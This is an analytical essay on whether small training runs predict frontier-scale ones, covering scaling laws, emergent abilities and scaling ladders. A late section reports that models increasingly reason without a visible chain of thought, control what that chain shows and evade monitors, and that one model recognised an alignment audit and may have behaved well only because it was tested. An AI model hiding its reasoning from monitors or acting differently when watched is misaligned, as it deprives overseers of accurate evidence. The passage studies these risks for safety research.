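Results from small runs can be badly misleading about changes of method, such as a new architecture, optimizer or rule for sizing models. The gain from the best-studied change seems to have grown from eightfold in tiny models to several hundredfold in large ones. This is not enough to establish the second premise, though, because a lab can also measure how a gain changes across small runs and extrapolate.

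### Gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) training operations to match the performance the old method reaches with C.

Whether the gain changes depends on the slopes of the two methods' scaling laws. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below. The part above the floor, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of compute. If it is a × C^(−α) with the old method and b × C^(−β) with the new one, then

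f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

When α and β are equal, the gain does not depend on C, so one small-scale test is enough to measure it. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods' lines are parallel. When β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^(1 − α/β). When β is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute grows, until the old method is better.

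### The transformer's growing advantage

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time in a modern model. Their model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models.

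Most of the improvements were small. The largest gain, 1.87, came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal values. The AdamW optimizer gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler one, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44. A newer activation function gave 1.17, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but when the researchers undid all four together, the loss was only a factor of 1.33, or 2.7 when they compared individual training curves instead of fitted ones. They liken this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A lab that tests changes one at a time and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate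 the combined gain.

The researchers then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so by the formula above, the transformer's gain nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

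The other changes tested had little or no effect on the slope. A transformer without the four newer components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. At small sizes, all the innovations in the ablations, including the transformer itself, together produced less than a tenfold gain.

To see what this means for large models, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM came to about 3,360. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data contributed 3.7. Everything else contributed about 2.6, including a factor of 2 that they took from other studies. Because gains multiply, they measured each share on a logarithmic scale:

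ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

So two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the extrapolated gain.

That figure depends on a very long extrapolation. By the usual estimate, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers extrapolated its trend to about 65,000 times as much compute. The final experiments took three days on eight older-generation chips. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter on an earlier version of the paper described the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and noted that the pattern could change with scale.

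Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. A better-tuned LSTM might also scale better, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs.

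Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest in small runs, and that some methods might even hurt performance there and help only at full size. But they detected the transformer's steeper slope with models of at most 29 million parameters. A lab with the same results would have had good reason to choose the transformer, even without knowing whether the gain at full size was a factor of 100 or 1,000.

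The history of successful methods may also be a biased sample. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best in large runs because compute was growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs.

### How small runs misled large ones

The other scale-dependent change, the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, is the clearest case in which results from small runs were a poor guide to large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to small models and concluded that a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher,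 with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted new scaling laws to more than 400 models and concluded that when the compute budget grows tenfold, parameters and training tokens should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests.

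Comparing the two rules in one small run would not have exposed the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching, treating Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss law as correct. It gives a gain factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The old rule was about as good as the new one at the sizes where researchers had tested it, but fell further behind at larger sizes.

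Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the error came from the learning-rate schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and rejected it. They reproduced the original result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. If the best model size grows as C^a, Hoffmann and colleagues put a at about 0.50. The reproduction gave 0.86 on one dataset, and three corrections removed nearly all of the difference:

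- Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute for the last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token. This omission understates the compute of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. Including the layer brought a down to 0.70.
- Every model had the same warmup, an opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually. It was so long that the smallest models were still warming up when they should have finished training. A shorter warmup for smaller models brought a to 0.60.
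- Every model also had the same batch size, so the smallest ones got only a few hundred training steps. Choosing the batch size and optimizer settings for each model brought a to 0.52.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to a related mistake. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song trained five models, each with fewer than 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.74 when they left the embeddings out of the count and 0.49 when they included them.

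Even very small runs could therefore have given the right answer. The original error came from how the researchers set up and measured their runs, and it was worst at the smallest sizes. But both explanations came after the Chinchilla result, when researchers already knew which answer to look for. In 2020 the fit looked good, and labs spent two years training badly proportioned models.

Larger tests exposed the problem, but they did not have to be full size. Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. In one of the Hoffmann team's three methods, the largest runs took 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.5% of Gopher's compute. Runs of that size were enough to predict that Gopher should have been four times smaller.

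### Where the largest advances came from

Some researchers think the most valuable methods need large runs even to be discovered. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt in small runs but help a lot in large ones. From published results, they classify the transformer, with a gain of 20 to 50, and mixture of experts, with a gain of 7 to 11, as compute-dependent. Mixture of experts splits parts of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The compute-independent methods had gains below 2.

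Henry Josephson, a member of the team, concluded from this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent methods may account for 99% of the cumulative gain.

The team's own experiments can't support so much. Josephson's essay describes one model with about 165 million parameters, and a single size can't show how a gain changes with size. The current version of the paper describes two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and gives these gains over a baseline:

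| Method | Team's classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods improved with size, as the classification predicts, but neither beat the baseline. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile, because in the larger model both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

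Training loss was also the wrong test for multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a trained model needs to generate text. In its inventor's tests, it cut the time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 with almost no drop in quality. An engineer can calculate the memory saving for a model of any size without training one.

A published reply to Josephson made the more basic objection that researchers first found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10¹⁹ operations. Sanderson and colleagues' figures for the two original versions of the transformer, 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹, are consistent with this. A single H100 chip can do 10¹⁹ operations in about seven hours, and the largest run to date used a hundred million times as many. The reply acknowledged that these three large advances are not typical, since big improvements are the easiest to notice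 in small runs, and that labs may have needed larger experiments to develop the versions they use now.

The current paper accepts part of this argument, noting that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent methods in smaller experiments. Josephson had also responded to a similar argument from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks labs can extrapolate from small runs. Josephson said that leading labs now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, and that researchers can probably identify promising methods from experiments of this size. If so, a lab needs a lot of compute for research but few results from frontier-scale runs.

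The disagreement depends on both the scale at which a gain is largest and the scale at which researchers can first detect it. A gain that grows with compute is largest at full size, but researchers may detect it at much smaller scales as a difference in slope. For example, Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and found that the gain from mixture of experts over a dense model grows as a power of compute. Their formula predicted that one design would have a gain of over 7 at 10²² operations. They then trained a model of that design, which used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. After training on the same trillion tokens, the sparse model had a slightly lower loss and had used about a seventh of the compute.

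Earlier researchers got the direction of this trend wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a study in which the benefit of mixture of experts shrank as models grew, but pointed out that it trained every model on the same number of tokens, which could have hidden some of the improvement. Estimates of the gain still vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study that found a gain of about 20-fold at only 10²⁰ operations.

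Except for the memory saving, all of these gains concern loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines scale-dependent progress for capabilities as well, but leaves measuring it to future work.

### When the slopes are close

The advantages of the transformer and mixture of experts are so large that a rough estimate of the slope is enough to choose them. Labs more often choose between methods that are close in performance. Josephson quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and only occasionally 10 times.

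Optimizers show how hard it can be to measure how an improvement's value changes with scale. Several new ones adjust whole matrices of parameters together, whereas AdamW, the standard choice, adjusts each parameter separately. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the new optimizers' speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4x in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x in models with 1.2 billion. A lab that extrapolated this trend would not adopt the new optimizers.

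Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, got a different result over nearly the same range. The gain stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the learning rate and other settings correctly for each size, but it quickly disappeared with incorrect adjustments. They think differences in these settings probably explain most of the disagreement between studies. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% error in loss can become a 40% error in estimated compute, so slightly worse tuning at larger sizes can make the gain appear to shrink with scale.

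A made-up example shows how much precision a lab may need. Let C be compute in multiples of a small run. Method A has a reducible loss of C^(−0.050) and method B has 1.05 × C^(−0.055). In the small run itself, B's loss is 5% higher, and B needs about 2.4 times as much compute to match A. But B's slope is steeper, and the two methods are equal when

1.05 = C^0.005, or C = 1.05^200 ≈ 17,000

If the small run takes 10²² operations, B becomes better than A at about 1.7 × 10²⁶. A lab that compared the two only at 10²² would choose A for its 10²⁷ run, which would need about 19% more compute to match B.

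The crossing point is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. The table shows where it falls if the gap is slightly larger or smaller than 0.005, with B still 5% worse in the small run.

| Gap between exponents | B's loss at 100 times the small run | B's loss at 1,000 times | Methods are equal at | B's gain over A at 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 2.1% higher | 0.7% higher | about 3,400 times | 1.50 |
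| 0.005 | 2.6% higher | 1.4% higher | about 17,000 times | 1.19 |
| 0.004 | 3.1% higher | 2.1% higher | about 200,000 times | 0.95 |

With a gap of 0.006, B is worth 50% more compute at full size, while with a gap of 0.004 it is still slightly worse than A. At 100 times the small run, the loss differs by only about half a percentage point from one row to the next. Tian and colleagues counted a model's settings as near-optimal if they gave a loss within 0.25% of the best one, so imperfect tuning of both methods could produce an error as large as the difference between rows. Gundlach and colleagues' fits had statistical errors of up to 0.001 in the exponent. An error of that size hardly matters for the transformer and the LSTM, whose exponents differ by 0.026, but it is enough to change whether A or B is better at full size.

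The ranking of methods can also reverse in real experiments as compute grows. Forethought describes a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was limited, but not filtering at all worked best when there was enough compute.

For choices of method, then, the second premise is weakest for the most valuable improvements, because small runs can usually reveal a much better slope if researchers test several sizes and tune each one properly. The premise is stronger for improvements worth 20% or 50% of a run's compute, which at full size could still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A near-frontier experiment helps with these. In the example, it would be 1,000 times the size of the small run, so the lab would have to extrapolate a hundredfold instead of a hundred-thousandfold.

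## Capabilities that small models do not show

Those comparisons all measured loss, but labs train models for their abilities. If an ability stays at chance level in every small run and appears only at full size, the small runs have no slope to measure, so more careful measurement won't help. Emergent capabilities could therefore be the best evidence for the second premise.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

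In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which language models performed at about chance level up to a certain size and much better beyond it. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests, often giving credit only for a completely correct answer. When they scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how close each answer was to the right one, performance improved gradually with size.

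Suppose a task has ten steps, any single error makes the answer wrong, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance that a 100-question test finds no correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
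| 80% | 10.7% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost 0 |

Suppose five models are each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, then tested on problems that take many steps to solve. A researcher who counts only complete answers will probably see almost no successes from the first two models and would not expect the last one to solve a third of the problems. A researcher who scores each step separately sees 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy in the first three models, and can predict 90% for the fifth. For a task like this, the small runs contain the information needed for the prediction, and the researcher only has to score them differently.

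The prediction has to be quite accurate, though. If the researcher expects 85% per step instead of 90%, the forecast for the whole task falls from 35% to 20%. Forecasts for longer tasks are even more sensitive to per-step accuracy. Over a hundred steps, raising that accuracy from 98% to 99% raises the share of attempts finished without an error from 13% to 37%.

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way, because the score also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 2%, 6% and 12% to the right answer, and 5%, 8% and 9% to the most probable wrong answer. The loss on the right answer falls steadily, from 3.9 to 2.8 to 2.1, but only the third model answers correctly. A researcher would have to track both probabilities to predict the change in score.

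A jump that comes from how a task is scored can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a working program has little use for one with nine correct steps out of ten. The jump also matters for reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to learn from, as in Ruthenis's example. In 1,000 attempts at the ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about 350 times.

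*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later studies that choosing a metric carefully reduces irregular jumps in performance but doesn't eliminate them. Some tasks remain "stubbornly emergent", a phrase that *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) quotes from one of those studies.

### How many abilities improve predictably

Lourie and colleagues wanted to know whether such tasks are rare exceptions. They went back to an earlier project that had tested language models on 46 tasks and checked how performance changed as pretraining loss fell. In the best case, performance follows a simple curve such as

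y = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on held-out text, y is the task score, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the smaller models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed a curve of this kind closely.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks (61%) into five groups, and only the "breakthrough" group had the sudden rise that people usually mean by emergence. In the other four groups, performance got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell again, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend. Tasks on which better models do worse are also a problem for a lab that relies on small runs, but a different problem from abilities that haven't appeared yet.

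Some of the irregularity came from how researchers set up the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project, whose models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The first project had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. The trend was clearer in the first project, which covered a wider range of losses.

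The 39% measures current practice on fairly small models, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, and better methods could raise it. They compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers worked out how. For now, a lab can't assume that an ability will follow a predictable curve just because loss does.

### What equal loss does and does not tell a researcher

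Pretraining loss is still a surprisingly good guide to ability when the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one part of the training recipe at a time and looked at how loss on ordinary text related to loss on test questions. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models they trained themselves and some from published ones. The relationship followed the formula

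L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where L_text and L_test are the two losses, E_text and E_test are the lowest values each could reach with that training data, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the architecture hardly moved this curve. Mamba, which is not a transformer, fell on nearly the same line as the transformer Llama. Model size, context length (how much text a model can read at once) and optimizer settings made little or no difference, and how text was split into tokens made only a small one. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly. Two models with the same training data and the same loss should therefore perform about equally well on the test questions, however they reached that loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence.

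If a lab's small runs predict that architecture B will reach a lower loss than architecture A at full size on the same data, B should also be better at most abilities that improve as loss falls. The lab doesn't need to know which abilities those are to choose between the two. The evidence on scale-dependent improvements therefore probably applies to abilities as well as loss, at least for architectures and optimizers.

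The lab can't use the correspondence between loss and task performance to predict which ability will appear next. Suppose every model so far has a loss above 0.80 and scores at chance on some task. New models trained on the same data to a loss of 0.75 should all score about the same on it, but the lab can't tell from existing models whether that score will be 25% or 90%. An AI system that had learned from a million small runs could be excellent at ranking designs and still be unable to predict the score, because none of those runs reached 0.75.

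Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured loss on the correct answers rather than the share of questions a model got right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Mamba never did better than chance, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the formula as closely as it did on other tests. This is an encouraging early sign of progress, but it could not be used to predict when the model would start to answer correctly.

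Applying the result to frontier-scale models also requires a long extrapolation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with about 0.4 billion parameters. By the usual estimate, each took around 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, about one fifty-millionth of the compute used in the largest run.

#### Why new data breaks the comparison

Choosing a data mix is harder because the lab has to vary the training data, which would otherwise need to stay fixed. To compare models trained on different data, a researcher has to measure their loss on some common text, and the choice of text can determine which model has the lower loss. Lourie and colleagues give an example with two training datasets, C4, which is cleaned web text, and RedPajama, which mixes web text with code, books and other sources.

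On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, C4 and RedPajama gave the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, RedPajama looked better with loss measured on C4 and worse with loss measured on code.

The likely reason is that a RedPajama model has seen more code and so predicts it better than a C4 model that performs similarly on English. If the two have the same loss on code, the C4 model probably had to become better at language in general to reach that loss. Both measurements are valid, but neither directly shows which dataset produces the more useful model.

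This makes the second premise stronger for data than for architecture. A lab may want to know whether a larger share of mathematics in the training data will produce a model that can do research-level proofs. It has to test for that ability, or for something that predicts it, because it can't rely on overall loss. Its small models may do no better than chance on either test.

### Looking for early signs

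One way around the problem is to make an ability appear in weaker models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that performed at chance on a task when shown only a few examples of it, and asked whether a future model would do better. They found that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, moves the jump above chance to weaker models, and that the point where the jump comes varies with the amount of fine-tuning data. They fitted a curve to these points and used it to predict when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

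"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its method on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday reasoning and grammar. Larger public models had already shown a sudden improvement on each, so the predictions could be checked. Using only small models, the method could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute had improved in this way.

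A fourfold increase in compute is a small range for a lab that wants to learn from small runs. To predict what a run of 10²⁷ operations will be able to do, the lab would need a model trained with at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is already frontier-scale. The method is more useful for predicting what the successors to the latest large model will be able to do. If the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, a fourfold increase takes about 11 months.

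Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task, so researchers have to think of the ability first. This is easy for school mathematics, but they wouldn't know what to fine-tune for if no model had the ability and no benchmark covered it.

### Which abilities came at which loss

OpenAI's loss record is the most direct evidence so far on how abilities appear as frontier models improve. Pachocki published the losses and linked some of them to what the models could do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, summarises the order in which the abilities appeared as fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems.

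The loss levels appear in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. At about 0.76, they began producing one new result after another on open problems. OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year before solutions suddenly started appearing in staff chat threads.

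The change in loss behind this was small and gradual. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, according to 机器之心. Converted into probabilities, these mean that the typical chance the model gives to the actual next token rose from about 40% to 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, however, the improvement multiplies to

e^(100 × (0.904 − 0.761)) ≈ 1.6 million

so the newer model typically gives the whole passage a probability 1.6 million times higher. Writing a proof is not the same as predicting a passage of code, but both require many steps in a row to go well. A proof also counts only if it is complete. The sudden run of mathematical results is what we would expect if models had been getting steadily better at the individual steps, as in the ten-step example.

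Even if that explanation is right and the ability was predictable in principle, nobody used the explanation to predict it. When OpenAI published the record, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented, as quoted by Mowshowitz, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". That claim is too sweeping to check, but OpenAI's own staff were best placed to predict the result, since they had the loss curve and the test results, and according to 虎嗅网 the former mathematicians among them still found the experience almost surreal.

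According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI expects that models could again acquire transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what those abilities will be, and current tests may not cover them. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate that Cotra and Denain fitted to this year's models, OpenAI will reach that range two and a half to four months after that model. Pachocki also thinks, by analogy with mathematics, that deep-learning research could have a similar wave of advances around 2027. However, answers in mathematics are much easier to check than the effect of a new architecture at full size.

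The record has weaknesses as a guide to which loss levels matter. It comes from one company and measures loss on that company's code, so a new data mix with more code could lower the loss without improving the model at much else. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord raises the concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the held-out sample was small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is impressed by how well loss still tracks real-world performance, but would like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how large a training run each loss level required.

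### What loss leaves out

In its December reply, Anthropic agreed that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan objected to basing a limit on AI development on loss, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below, from 机器之心's account of his post, compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

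| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can't be compared between the two companies, but within each company, scores clearly did not depend on loss alone. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

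These results don't contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who studied models before any reinforcement learning. But they mean that a lab can't infer a finished model's abilities from its base model's loss, even if it has seen many other base models with the same loss. Someone who knew only GPT-4o would have badly underestimated what its base model could become.

o3's gains count both for and against the second premise. They did not require a larger pretraining run, so a lab could discover them by doing more work on a base model it already had. But a small base model might have succeeded too rarely for reinforcement learning to bring these abilities out. The relevant experiment needs a base model just good enough for the training to work, which would be larger than a tiny model but not necessarily the largest available.

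Loss can also change without much effect on the finished model. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or adding a second training objective. Either change could raise a model's loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning. A lab that used loss to choose between two recipes that differ in this way would be relying on a difference that later disappears.

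Over a larger range, lower loss still goes with greater ability. Anthropic's unreleased November model has a loss 0.012 lower than Claude Fable 5.2's and scores 6.9 points higher. Smaller differences in loss predict ability less reliably. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

### Behaviour that safety researchers cannot study in advance

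The same problem affects alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. If a kind of misbehaviour depends on an ability that appears only in larger models, the records of earlier models will contain no examples of it, and neither people nor AI systems can learn from those records which safeguards work against it.

One documented case is reasoning that a model does not write down. Current models usually work through hard problems in a chain of thought, a written record of intermediate steps, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. A November 2026 OpenAI study, described by 虎嗅网, found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more complex reasoning without a visible chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning may make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI has already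 found GPT-6 Astra somewhat harder to monitor, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request.

This trend is gradual, so researchers can measure it in weaker models and extrapolate. But they can't use a weaker model to test whether their safeguards would catch a complete harmful plan that the model never writes down. A model that can do only three steps of reasoning silently will have to write out a ten-step plan, which the monitor can read. Researchers could train it to hide more of its reasoning, much as Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to make an ability appear in less capable models, but they would then be testing the monitor on behaviour they had designed themselves.

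Larger models can be safer than small ones. Anthropic ran an automated alignment audit on four models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger base models learn more from alignment training, and thinks the models that monitor them can improve in the same way.

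Fable 5.2 scored better in the audit, but it also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Some of the improvement could come from recognising the audit and behaving well for that reason. An audit method developed on models that cannot recognise a test would not detect this, and would make the largest model look safer than it is.

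## Predicting large runs from small ones

Labs settle much of a large model's design by training a series of small models and extrapolating. A lab can't afford to repeat the large run but can afford many small ones, so the second premise depends largely on how accurately the small runs predict the large one. Researchers have predicted the loss of a single design to within 1% from runs with about a hundredth of the compute. The effects of training data and reinforcement learning are harder to predict.

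### Building a ladder

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a version of the method, which the company calls a scaling ladder. The ladder has eight models, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (those that a model uses on each token). The number of layers determines nearly all the other dimensions, so the models differ in size but keep the same proportions. To test a change, the researchers train the altered design at several sizes and compare its curve with that of the existing ladder. They use several sizes because the benefit of a new method or dataset often shrinks as compute grows. If they accept the change, it becomes part of the ladder for the next test.

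In general, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train models of several sizes on different amounts of text.
2. Tune each one by trying different hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters).
3. Fit a formula to the best results.
4. Use the formula to predict the loss of a larger model that played no part in the fit, then train that model and compare.
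5. If the prediction was good, extrapolate to full size.

The most common formula is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where L is the predicted loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The constant ε is the irreducible loss, or floor. The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from having a limited model, and η/d^κ is the extra loss from having limited data. The constants ζ and η set the size of these two terms, and the exponents ι and κ set how quickly they shrink.

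Training takes about c = 6pd operations. At the best split of a fixed budget between parameters and tokens, ιζ/p^ι equals κη/d^κ. The two terms therefore shrink together as the budget grows, which gives

L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι+κ))

If both exponents are 0.35, for example, the reducible loss falls as c^(−0.175), so ten times as much compute cuts it by about a third.

Adding the two terms assumes that model size and data act independently. *Skaling* (2026) found that this works well for balanced models but gives errors of several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. Microsoft AI avoids the problem by keeping tokens per parameter constant in each comparison, which reduces the formula to a curve in compute alone. Its researchers then calculate the new design's compute-equivalent gain over the old one.

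They can do the same with training time. On the four smallest models, one arrangement of mixture-of-experts layers had a gain of 1.03 measured in operations but only 0.82 measured in time, because it ran less efficiently on their chips. A lab that looked only at operations would have chosen the slower design.

### Carrying settings up to a large model

A lab can't try hundreds of settings on its largest model, so it tunes a small one and carries the settings up, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. Widening a network normally changes the size of each update relative to the weights it alters, which changes the best learning rate. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, keeps this ratio steady by shrinking the initial weights and the learning rate as layers get wider, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains. If a learning rate of 0.01 works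 best for hidden layers 256 units wide, the rule gives about 0.0003 for layers 8,192 units wide. Other labs find the best learning rate at several model sizes and fit a curve to the results. According to *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), μP alone is not enough for a frontier-scale run because it does not directly cover training on much more data. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports tuning separate settings for different parts of a model with 50 million parameters and carrying them up to one with 1 billion.

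### Why small models need so much tuning

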